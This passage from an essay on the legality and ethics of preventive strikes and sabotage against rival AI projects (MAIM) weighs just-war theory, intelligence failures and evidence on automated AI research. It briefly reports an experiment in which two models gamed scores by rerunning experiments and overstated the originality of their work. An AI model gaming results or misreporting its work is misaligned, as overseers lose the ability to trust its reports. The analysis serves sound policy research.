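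Article 2(4) also bans threats of force. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it in the same circumstances would be. If bombing a rival's data centre in peacetime is illegal, so is an official policy of threatening to do it, even if the threat is never carried out.

### Sabotage that falls short of force

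Most cyber sabotage does not count as force. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, in which a saboteur corrupts a model's training data so that the model performs badly, is unlikely to qualify. An operation that wrecked a data centre's machinery or caused a deadly power failure would be more likely to qualify. Little state practice shows where the line lies, and no state has formally called the Stuxnet worm a use of force, even though it damaged Iranian centrifuges.

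Sabotage short of force still breaks the rule against intervention if it is coercive and concerns matters that a state is entitled to decide for itself, such as its economic or scientific policy. According to Corn and Jensen, whether sabotage is coercive depends on the outcome the saboteur intends. Corrupting data to dictate China's choices might be coercive, while a carefully limited operation that only slowed its research might not be.

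That distinction is awkward for MAIM. A saboteur who says nothing and only wants to slow a rival down is more likely to stay within the law. But MAIM works by making the rival change its plans, so a government has to let the rival know that sabotage will continue until it does. A clearer message makes the policy a better deterrent but also makes it look more like coercion.

Corn and Jensen conclude that international law does not forbid all sabotage of another country's AI. Some governments would object, including France, which holds that a cyber operation with harmful effects on its territory can violate its sovereignty even if it coerces nobody. On that view, even quiet, limited sabotage could be unlawful. Britain denies that any such separate rule exists.

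### Countermeasures and the plea of necessity

A state may sometimes take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make another state stop breaking the law. They may not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury. Corn and Jensen find that AI research is in most cases not even an unlawful intervention, so a rival's progress would not justify countermeasures. A treaty banning such research could change that for its members. Without one, the victim of the first sabotage is more likely to have the right to take countermeasures than the state that carried it out.

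The plea of necessity fits the danger of a runaway AI better because it does not require anyone to have done wrong. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the plea's limits in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state may break an obligation if it has no other way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and if doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of the state affected or of the international community. The Commission gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil after other measures had failed.

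"Imminent" has a wider meaning in a plea of necessity than in the *Caroline* test. In 1997, the International Court of Justice considered such a plea from Hungary, which had abandoned its part of a Danube dam project for fear of environmental damage. The Court said that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. Hungary lost, partly because the dangers it feared were too uncertain. A plea based on forecasts of superintelligence would probably fail for the same reason, unless evidence from inside the AI project showed that its owner was losing control.

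Necessity has two further limits that matter for AI. A state cannot plead it if it helped to create the danger, which might rule out a government that had itself been racing towards superintelligence. The plea also cannot excuse breaking a peremptory rule, such as the ban on aggression. It could perhaps cover a cyber operation short of force that shut down a runaway system after every warning had failed, but not an air raid on the building that housed it.

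### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. In Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt call the attacks unprecedented and describe fires, power cuts and further damage during the firefighting. Inverarity's *The world’s internet infrastructure is under threat* (2026) reports that two large banks had trouble with their mobile and telephone services, and the region's main taxi and delivery app took 48 hours to recover fully. Lawfare notes that American and Israeli forces also reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March.

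Iran claimed that the US military used the Amazon sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations. It did not say that it was trying to stop anybody from building superintelligence. The Intercept (2026) reported that nobody outside knew whether the sites did any military work. It also reported that an Iranian news agency then listed dozens of other facilities as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", including Microsoft and Google data centres.

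Once a war is under way, a commercial data centre can be a lawful target. According to *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026), the site must make an effective contribution to military action through its use or purpose, and destroying it must bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. An attacker must do everything feasible to check this beforehand, and must treat the site as civilian if doubt remains. Even if the site is a military target, the attacker must look for ways to reduce the expected harm to civilians, and may not attack if that harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

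Cloud computing makes these rules hard to apply. Providers move work between buildings according to demand, so an outsider can rarely tell what a particular data centre is processing. The same building may handle target lists for an army and payments for a supermarket. Buzatu concludes that the public record does not show that the Iranian strikes were lawful. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Opinio Juris, 2026) goes further and calls them likely war crimes. That is a fair inference if Iran had no specific evidence about the buildings it hit, but Iran has not revealed what it knew. Even good evidence about the buildings would not have shown that Iran was entitled to use force against the Emirates or Bahrain.

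Attacking a data centre where companies train new models would often be harder to justify than attacking one that already serves an army. The legal test for a military target allows for a site's intended future use, but the military advantage has to be definite, and a general-purpose model may have no settled military role until long after its training ends. Attacks under MAIM would therefore hit AI projects when their military use is hardest to prove.

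In July 2026 Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported that in September Amazon still could not restore the Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, and that customers had to shift their work to other regions. Hendrycks and Khoja were right that such buildings are vulnerable, but much of the work moved elsewhere, as Abecassis would have predicted. Moving a frontier training run would be harder than moving a taxi app, because few places have enough of the right chips, but a large company with data centres on several continents might manage it.

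## Whether people may be attacked for a danger that has not matured

Destroying a laboratory or a data centre usually kills some of the people inside. The law on first strikes mostly concerns what states owe one another, but these people also have a claim not to be killed, and they may not yet have done anything to lose it.

Suppose a hostile state is two years from finishing a weapon that could kill 300,000 people in a neighbouring country. Its president often says that the neighbour should not exist, and the two countries fought a war ten years ago. He has ordered the weapon, but the neighbour's spies have found no plan to use it. A night raid would destroy the laboratory and kill about 60 people: 20 scientists, 30 conscripts on guard duty and 10 relatives in the staff housing.

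### Walzer's sufficient threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer rejects an old balance-of-power argument for preventive war, that a state may attack a rival that is growing too strong because fighting now will do less damage than fighting later. As David Luban explains in *Preventive War* (2004), Walzer thinks that states that reasoned this way would fight countless wars to no purpose, and that nobody could make the necessary calculations because nobody can rerun history to learn which wars were worth fighting. Walzer's deeper objection is that people who argue this way treat war as one more tool of policy and overlook what changes when people begin to kill one another.

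Walzer thinks it matters what the opposing soldiers are doing. An army massed to attack is the instrument of an aggressive government, but a state that attacks because of a distant danger kills soldiers who are "engaged in entirely legitimate (non-threatening) activities".

Walzer allows force earlier than Webster did. A state may strike when it faces a "sufficient threat", by which he means a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. Boasts and the ordinary preparations of an arms race do not count, unless those preparations break an agreed limit. He considers Israel's first strike in 1967 legitimate even though he thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start a war. Egypt could keep its regular troops on the border indefinitely, but Israel depended on reservists who could not stay in uniform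 for long, so waiting would have left it open to attack at any time.

The laboratory probably falls short of this standard. The president's speeches are closer to boasting than to a manifest intent, and the weapon is not ready to use. The case for attacking it would be stronger if he had promised by treaty not to build the weapon. But Walzer also says more generally that a state may answer threats of war with force if failing to do so would "seriously risk" its territory or independence. A government could stretch that to cover the laboratory, and Walzer admits that such words leave much to judgement.

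### What makes a person liable

In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people become liable to attack through moral responsibility for an unjust threat, which can begin long before anyone poses the threat. A person is liable if he has acted in such a way that attacking him would not wrong him. In the traditional theory of just war, soldiers become liable by actively posing a threat. On that view, a preventive war would have no legitimate targets, because it begins before anyone poses a threat.

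McMahan imagines that an illness will soon leave you paralysed in hospital for a time. Your enemy has written a detailed plan in his diary to kill you there, the police do not believe you, and nobody else can protect you. McMahan thinks you may kill your enemy first because, although he has not attacked you, he has made himself responsible for the danger you face by planning the murder. McMahan would say the same of an enemy who had only formed a firm intention, if you could be certain of it. An earlier wrong can also make someone liable if it raises the risk of a later attack, as when a violent husband holds his wife captive or a state keeps weapons that it had agreed to give up.

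Liability at the laboratory therefore depends largely on what the president intends. If he is planning an unjust attack, he is responsible for the threat, and scientists who know what the weapon is for are also responsible to some degree. If he wants only a deterrent, there may be no unjust threat, and the scientists would not be liable even if the neighbour's fear is reasonable. On McMahan's view, the president might still be liable, because bluffing can make a person liable to the force it provokes.

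In *Comment on Michael Doyle's Tanner Lectures* (2007), McMahan describes a government that is secretly planning a war of aggression while its unsuspecting soldiers train at their bases. He argues that the soldiers are liable to attack because they committed themselves to obey orders when they enlisted or let themselves be conscripted. If their leaders then plot aggression, they share responsibility for it even though they have done nothing wrong. Wearing a uniform is not enough to make them liable, since an American who walked onto a Swedish base today and shot a soldier would be a murderer. Nor is it enough that they will attack later, because in a long war the enemy's schoolchildren will also grow up to fight.

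This still leaves out soldiers conscripted at gunpoint, those who would refuse to fight an unjust war, and those who will have left before it starts. If the guards at the laboratory serve for 18 months, all of them will be home by the time the weapon is finished. Liability also comes in degrees. Soldiers who joined the army of an aggressive dictatorship bear more responsibility than soldiers who joined that of a peaceful democracy, so only a graver threat can justify killing the democracy's soldiers.

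McMahan concedes that his answer makes liability partly a matter of luck. A recruit in a peaceful country can lose his protection because of a cabinet meeting he never heard about. That is hard to accept, but the main alternative, Rousseau's view that war is a relation between states and not between individuals, is worse. It would make soldiers liable for whatever their leaders plan and, as McMahan points out, would make every civilian liable too.

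McMahan concludes that preventive war can be just in principle but is very rarely justified in practice, partly because nobody can directly observe what other people plan to do. Randall Dipert, another philosopher, likewise argues that the morality of striking first depends on how well the attacker can justify its belief in the threat.

McMahan nevertheless sees a very strong case for Israel's raid on Osirak. He quotes a Baghdad newspaper that told Iranians in 1980 not to fear the reactor, because Iraq intended to use it against "the Zionist enemy". He also says the raid caused no casualties, which contradicts what Ireland's delegate told the Security Council. If the delegate was right, Israel needed a justification for the deaths as well as for destroying a building. The comparison with the murderer's diary is also inexact, because McMahan accepts that Israel had no reason to expect a particular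 attack at a particular time.

### Killing people who are not liable

The relatives in the staff housing are not liable, and perhaps none of the guards are. Killing them would wrong them, so the neighbour would have to show that the raid was the lesser evil. McMahan illustrates this justification with a boy of five whose genes make it more than 99 per cent likely that he will become a serial killer. Locking him up for life might be permissible, but only in the way a quarantine is, because the need to protect other people overrides his rights even though he has done nothing to lose them. Society would owe him compensation and as normal a life as possible. By the same reasoning, the neighbour would owe compensation to the families of innocent people killed in the raid, even if launching it was right.

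A lesser-evil justification has to meet a much higher standard. You may kill the enemy with the diary to save your own life, but you could not bomb a family's home to save one life. McMahan would allow a state to attack innocent people deliberately only if not going to war would have disastrous consequences when "considered impartially", so a government could not treat foreign deaths as less important than those of its own citizens.

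It also matters whether the attacker intends the deaths. If the neighbour wants to destroy machinery, the deaths in the staff housing are a side effect, and it should try to avoid them by striking on another night or using a smaller bomb. If it wants to kill the scientists so that they cannot rebuild, their deaths are a means of protecting other people. Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025 raises this problem. The killing would be very hard to justify unless the scientists were liable to attack.

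### When the stakes are enormous

The expected-harm argument for preventive force implies that a terrible enough danger can justify force even when it is unlikely. McMahan accepts that a distant threat can involve more expected harm than an imminent one. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2005) model the decision to use force against rogue states and argue that widening the right of self-defence may be proper under certain conditions.

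A fair calculation has to include the chances that the raid fails or starts a war. Suppose the raid would halve the chance of the weapon ever being used, but carries a one-in-ten risk of a war that would kill 50,000 people. Its expected death toll is 60 + (0.1 × 50,000) = 5,060. If *p* is the chance that the president would otherwise use the weapon, the raid saves an average of 0.5 × 300,000 × *p* = 150,000*p* lives. It therefore saves more lives than it takes, on average, if *p* is above about 3.4 per cent. That threshold falls to 0.34 per cent if the weapon could kill 3 million people, and to about one in 800,000 if it could kill all eight billion people on Earth.

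Higher stakes therefore lower the required probability if all else stays the same. But a weapon that could end humanity also makes a mistaken raid more dangerous, since the president might rush to finish the weapon or use it in revenge. At the break-even point, a raid would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of that catastrophe by even one in a million, and nobody can estimate risks that small.

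Harold Koh, then dean of Yale Law School, criticised similar reasoning in a discussion published as the Carnegie Council's *Striking First* (2008), citing the journalist Ron Suskind's account of how the Bush administration treated a 1 per cent chance of disaster as a certainty. Almost any government could find a 1 per cent chance that a rival would attack it.

The calculation also treats the 60 people at the laboratory as lives to be traded for others, whether or not they are liable, and counts killing people the same as failing to save them. One remedy is to give more weight to the deaths the raid causes. If each counted ten times, the break-even probability for the original weapon would rise from 3.4 to about 34 per cent. The choice of ten is arbitrary, and large enough stakes would outweigh any fixed weight. Someone who believes that killing innocent people as a means is never permissible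 would reject the whole calculation, but would have to accept that a state may sometimes have to let its cities be destroyed. A very high but finite standard seems more plausible, especially for deaths that are side effects.

### Luban's ban and its exception

Luban judges a rule allowing preventive war by what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He rejects a general permission, even for governments acting in good faith, because it would allow many more wars and the decision to fight would rest on forecasts. Reasonable people disagree about such forecasts, and fear makes people reason badly about them.

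A general permission would also apply to both sides, as Iraq's argument about Dimona showed. Luban adds that the permission itself would make rivals more dangerous to each other. He draws on Thomas Schelling's work on surprise attack, in which each of two rivals may have to shoot in self-defence because the other may be about to shoot for the same reason.

Henry Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, compares this with a world in which states seldom attack first. Each state can safely wait, which makes it safer for the others to wait too. The argument applies to a president who wants to keep his country and might leave a neighbour alone if he felt safe. Shue grants that it does not apply to terrorists who will attack regardless, because their enemies' decisions cannot make them more dangerous.

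McMahan would deny that both sides have the right to strike, since only the victim of an unjust threat may defend itself. But he adds that most people believe their own country's threats are just. The objection therefore shows that states should not adopt a general permission for preventive strikes, but it does not show that every such strike is wrong.

Luban makes an exception for rogue states, which he identifies by their militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of acting on it, and a growing capacity to threaten others. His model is Hitler's Germany in the mid-1930s. Against such a state, he would define imminence by probability instead of time, with a threshold of, say, 80 per cent. But a government needs evidence of what its enemy plans, and may not reach the threshold by adding up small risks over many years. If the chance of an attack is 10 per cent a year, the chance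 of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which passes 80 per cent after just over 15 years. Luban thinks it would be absurd to call that attack imminent, because a yearly risk of 10 per cent suggests that the enemy probably does not intend to attack.

He also limits the exception to physical threats. If a danger to a country's prosperity were enough, Japan could have justified Pearl Harbor by its dependence on imported raw materials. He would allow only the threatened state to strike, so an Iraqi nuclear programme might have justified a war by Iran or Israel but not by the United States.

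The president's record and speeches might make his country a rogue state, but without evidence that he plans to attack, the neighbour could not show that the probability of an attack was close to 80 per cent, so Luban's exception would not cover the raid. Reserving the right for the threatened state also leaves the decision to the government most likely to exaggerate the danger.

### Doyle's four standards

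Michael Doyle, a political scientist and former UN official, thinks the *Caroline* test is too strict and the Bush doctrine much too loose. He proposes that governments and the Security Council judge preventive action by four standards, quoted from his book in a Cato Institute review. Lethality is the likely loss of life if nobody removes the threat, and likelihood is the probability that the threat will occur. Legitimacy covers whether the response is proportionate, necessary and properly deliberated. Legality, as Doyle explains in the Carnegie Council discussion, covers both whether the threatening state has broken the law and whether the response departs from it as little as possible. He therefore defends the American blockade of Cuba in 1962 but would not have defended an invasion.

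The laboratory clearly meets the standard of lethality, but the evidence on likelihood is weak. A raid now would fail the test of legitimacy because sanctions or inspections still have two years to work. Legality depends on whether the president has broken a treaty, and even if so, Doyle would probably prefer a blockade that kept out essential parts to a raid. He describes the standards as a guide to deliberation, not a recipe, and does not say how far great lethality can make up for low likelihood.

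McMahan agrees with most of this but would add liability as a fifth standard. A raid could satisfy the other four even if most of the people it killed had done nothing to make themselves liable to attack.

Koh objects that clever lawyers could make the four standards fit almost any case. In 2000 he spent three days in meetings with Kim Jong-il, the leader of North Korea, and thought he could have used what he heard to argue that an attack met all four. Years of diplomacy followed instead. Koh would ban unilateral preventive strikes outright and let a leader who broke the ban plead necessity afterwards, as a driver might after running a red light to save a child.

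Doyle replies that governments should argue their case before they strike, not invent excuses later. He would require an American president to go to Congress and the Security Council first. If another state vetoed action without good reason, the president could ask Congress to declare war and then order a limited strike, which national and international commissions would investigate. The neighbour has two years, which is enough time for a similar procedure, and having to persuade sceptics might expose weak evidence. But the neighbour would lose the advantage of surprise, and the president it plans to attack could use the months of debate to move his equipment underground.

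## How well an emerging threat can be known in advance

Any case for striking early rests on a belief about what the enemy is building and how the enemy will use it. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003, they were wrong about almost every weapon they expected to find, even though their intelligence services had been watching the country for more than a decade and UN inspectors had spent seven years dismantling its weapons programmes.

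### Iraq's missing weapons

In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the American intelligence agencies said with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and they estimated its stock of chemical agents at 100 to 500 tonnes. Most of them thought that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade unless it was stopped, but the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented. A British government dossier had warned in September 2002 that Iraqi forces could use some of their weapons within 45 minutes of an order. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the Security Council that Iraq was making biological agents in laboratories mounted on trucks, and cited an eyewitness.

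After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the more than one thousand specialists of the Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons of mass destruction. Charles Duelfer, the group's final leader, reported in September 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to revive it. Iraq had also secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The group found only a small number of old chemical munitions and no credible sign that production had resumed. The biological programme had ended by 1996. Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions were gone, and he left outsiders unsure whether he still had one, largely to deter Iran. Analysts who judged Iraq by his ambitions were therefore partly right, but a strike could not have destroyed the weapons they described because Iraq did not have them.

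President Bush appointed a commission led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman to explain the failure. In March 2005 the commissioners called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements. The story of the mobile laboratories came almost entirely from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The CIA did not question him in person until a year after the invasion. Iraq had also tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were parts for uranium centrifuges. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts correctly thought the tubes were for ordinary artillery rockets, but their department agreed on other grounds that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

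The commission also found that analysts had seen more and more tanker trucks of a kind they associated with chemical weapons in satellite pictures of Iraqi ammunition depots. But the United States had begun photographing those depots much more often, which may be the only reason activity appeared to rise.

The commissioners traced these mistakes to analysts' assumption that Iraq must be hiding weapons because it had hidden them before. Analysts read the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment, and in effect demanded proof that Iraq had disarmed. The commission found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions, though its mandate did not cover how politicians then used the intelligence.

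In Britain a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, had reached similar conclusions in July 2004. It found that the dossier had placed more weight on the intelligence than it could bear, and that the 45-minute claim should not have appeared without an explanation of which weapons it meant. UN inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, carried out more than 700 inspections and found no stockpiles. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Security Council that he had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The inspectors had the best view of Iraq and were roughly right, but the governments planning the invasion discounted their findings. Butler's committee also faulted the British government, saying it was surprised that nobody in London had formally re-examined the intelligence as the inspection results came in.

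### The threats that nobody saw

The governments had a reason to distrust inspectors. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA had visited Iraq regularly and found its declared nuclear material in order. After the war, inspectors discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting. One method was an electromagnetic process that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned as inefficient, and Western agencies had not been looking for it. The inspectors concluded that Iraq might have had a bomb within a few years. Iraq then concealed most of its biological weapons programme until 1995.

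Other programmes surprised Washington too. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the CIA estimated that it would most probably have one in mid-1953. In May 1998 US agencies gave no warning of India's nuclear tests, even though American satellites were watching the test site.

Butler's committee found in British intelligence on Iraq "a tendency for assessments to be coloured by over-reaction to previous errors". Having underestimated Iraq in 1991, analysts leaned towards the worst case, and policymakers came to treat the worst case as the accepted view. A government cannot remove the risk of error by becoming more suspicious, because it then becomes more likely to overestimate threats.

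Famous intelligence failures are a biased sample, since governments rarely appoint commissions to explain correct forecasts. Israel, for example, seems to have been right that the building at al-Kibar in Syria was a nuclear reactor. The failures show that confident governments can be badly wrong in either direction, but we can't infer from them how often this happens.

### Why most alarms may be false

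Even an excellent detection method produces mostly false alarms if real threats are rare enough. Suppose intelligence agencies are watching 100 suspect projects, of which 5 are dangerous. Their method catches 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. On average it will flag 4.5 of the 5 dangerous projects and 9.5 of the 95 harmless ones, or 14 in total. About a third of the flagged projects are dangerous (4.5 ÷ 14 = 32 per cent), so a government that bombed every flagged project would destroy about two harmless ones for every dangerous one.

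The chance that a flagged project is dangerous depends heavily on the base rate, the share of suspect projects that are dangerous. If that share is *b*, the chance is 0.9*b* ÷ (0.9*b* + 0.1(1 − *b*)).

| Dangerous projects per 100 | Dangerous and flagged | Harmless but flagged | Share of flagged projects that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
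| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

The base rate would have to be about 31 per cent for certainty to reach the 80 per cent that Luban suggested for strikes on rogue states.

A stricter method would reduce false alarms. If it flagged only 1 per cent of harmless projects and 60 per cent of dangerous ones, about three-quarters of its alarms would be correct, but it would miss two of the five real threats. A second check on the 14 projects originally flagged does better. If it is as accurate as the first, it leaves about 5 projects, 4 of them dangerous. But this works only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's. Before the Iraq war, agencies in several countries agreed with one another, often because they were reading the same reports.

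Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurds, and it had lied to inspectors for years, so it was reasonable to start from the view that it very likely still had banned weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who studied the reviews in 2006, concluded that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to say that Iraq had disarmed. If Jervis is right, better analysis mainly helps a government see how much it does not know, which could still matter a great deal when it is deciding whether to attack.

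### What outsiders can see of an AI project

No rival AI project has yet given its owner overwhelming power, so there is no historical base rate for the projects that states might want to stop under MAIM. A government would have to guess the rate and then look for signs that a particular project could give its owner such power.

Some signs of an emerging threat are large and physical. A leading AI model needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity, all of which outsiders can estimate. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that rivals can probably observe one another fairly well as long as training takes many thousands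 of advanced chips, but that this could change. They add that threats of sabotage can keep the peace only if a project's security keeps out terrorists while still letting foreign governments see inside.

Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers that chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies for AI progress. New algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data can matter as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. DeepSeek built R1 with much less infrastructure than American companies were using.

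Arnold describes how American analysts could err in either direction. They might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence when it was preparing a national cloud computing service, or they might learn of a new model design too late. The research is also spread over many laboratories, with at least a dozen in the United States alone, and a government that fears sabotage has good reason to issue false information that makes its project look backward. Spying can make matters worse, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can usually also steal its methods, and the rival cannot tell which the spy came to do.

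Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could push states into miscalculated attacks, though they attribute this risk to the AI race itself rather than to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Even if they are right about the cause, a government deciding whether to strike would still be poorly informed.

### Where to draw the red line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at automated AI research, by which they mean only fully autonomous work, not today's AI-assisted research. They write that "disruption would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AI systems in a rival state were designing the next generation by themselves.

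Delaney replies that automation is gradual. A state could add a little more computing power and automate a few more tasks each month, without ever taking a step big enough to provoke a response. MIRI objects that outsiders could not monitor such a line. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point questions the common assumption that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

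Hendrycks and Khoja think that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested exactly how devastating the attack would have to be. Courts also enforce laws that use vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as empty as "AGI" would be useless, but they expect continuing talks to make a rough threshold clearer, and if talks fail, the first acts of sabotage to show that somebody had crossed it. Delaney gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, but is still more careful than it would be if it expected no response.

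An ambiguous threat can make a rival cautious, but it does not help the state that made the threat decide whether to carry it out. When a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, the victim knows that something has happened, even if it has not decided how to respond. Automated research, however, would take place inside a company's computers, and rivals might not know that it had begun.

### The signs at the end of 2026

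On a literal reading, nobody had crossed this red line by the end of November 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published that month, described AI agents that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas, while people still set research priorities and judge the results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks under human direction. The company aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028.

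It is much harder to judge how fast companies are approaching the line. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If so, automated research may not be far away.

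The same researchers found that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When they asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Doublings also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 had been much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Extrapolating the curve is therefore risky.

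*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that came closer to testing the red line itself. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recently published human method that neither model had seen. After they adjusted for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both described their work as more original than it was. Newer models that had probably seen the paper on the human method still failed to match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

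Misleading write-ups by AI systems also make a project harder to observe. A spy who stole a laboratory's internal reports might be reading an AI system's exaggerated account of its own success, which staff had not yet checked.

### When insiders disagree

Within two months, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave two different accounts of how much AI was helping it develop better AI. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company attributed its newest model's strong results to more computing power and investment. On 29 November The News International published an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's most senior executives, said AI's help in building its successors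 was a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts may be sincere, since the first reports a measurement and the second an executive's impression, and things may have changed in between. A foreign analyst who read only one of them might be reassured by the first or alarmed by the second. An analyst already convinced that Google was racing could dismiss the October figures as concealment, much as analysts in 2002 dismissed Iraq's denials.

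Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave outsiders much more access. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On one benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9 times for Anthropic's models alone and 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models.

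METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so the public cannot check it. Secrecy explains only part of the uncertainty. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. A foreign intelligence service that stole every file would have the same difficulty and would be unable to interview the researchers.

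Even when a company sets its own warning threshold, it can be unclear whether the threshold has been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The document's private version gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR reviewed both versions in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that time was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR believes that Anthropic has crossed it, as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

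Mowshowitz thinks the evidence suggests that AI could be improving itself without human help within a year. He also notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included. Outsiders who track published results would therefore have learned of it late, and counting chips would not have shown how much of the research AI was doing.

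*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion, also from internal data. It compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about work inside their companies. For tasks that the models complete 80 per cent of the time, the forecast length is 33 times what OpenAI measured and 41 times what Google measured. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's November figures, agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models. Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not released comparable data and may be further ahead.

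An outsider could reasonably conclude from this evidence that AI is speeding up research in at least one leading company, and that people still direct the work. That is a good reason to watch closely and press for inspections. But it falls far short of showing that a particular project is about to give its owner overwhelming power, let alone that the owner would use that power to attack. A twofold speed-up is compatible with full automation arriving next year, or being delayed for a decade because models still lack the necessary judgement.

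States could choose a red line that is easier to observe, such as a limit on computing power like the one proposed in a draft agreement. Inspectors can count chips with some confidence, but they cannot tell from a count whether a project is a bid for superintelligence or a large cloud service. Treating every project over the limit as a target would therefore produce many false alarms. Crossing the limit would be a better reason to inspect a project than to attack it.

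## What early strikes achieve and whether they make war more likely

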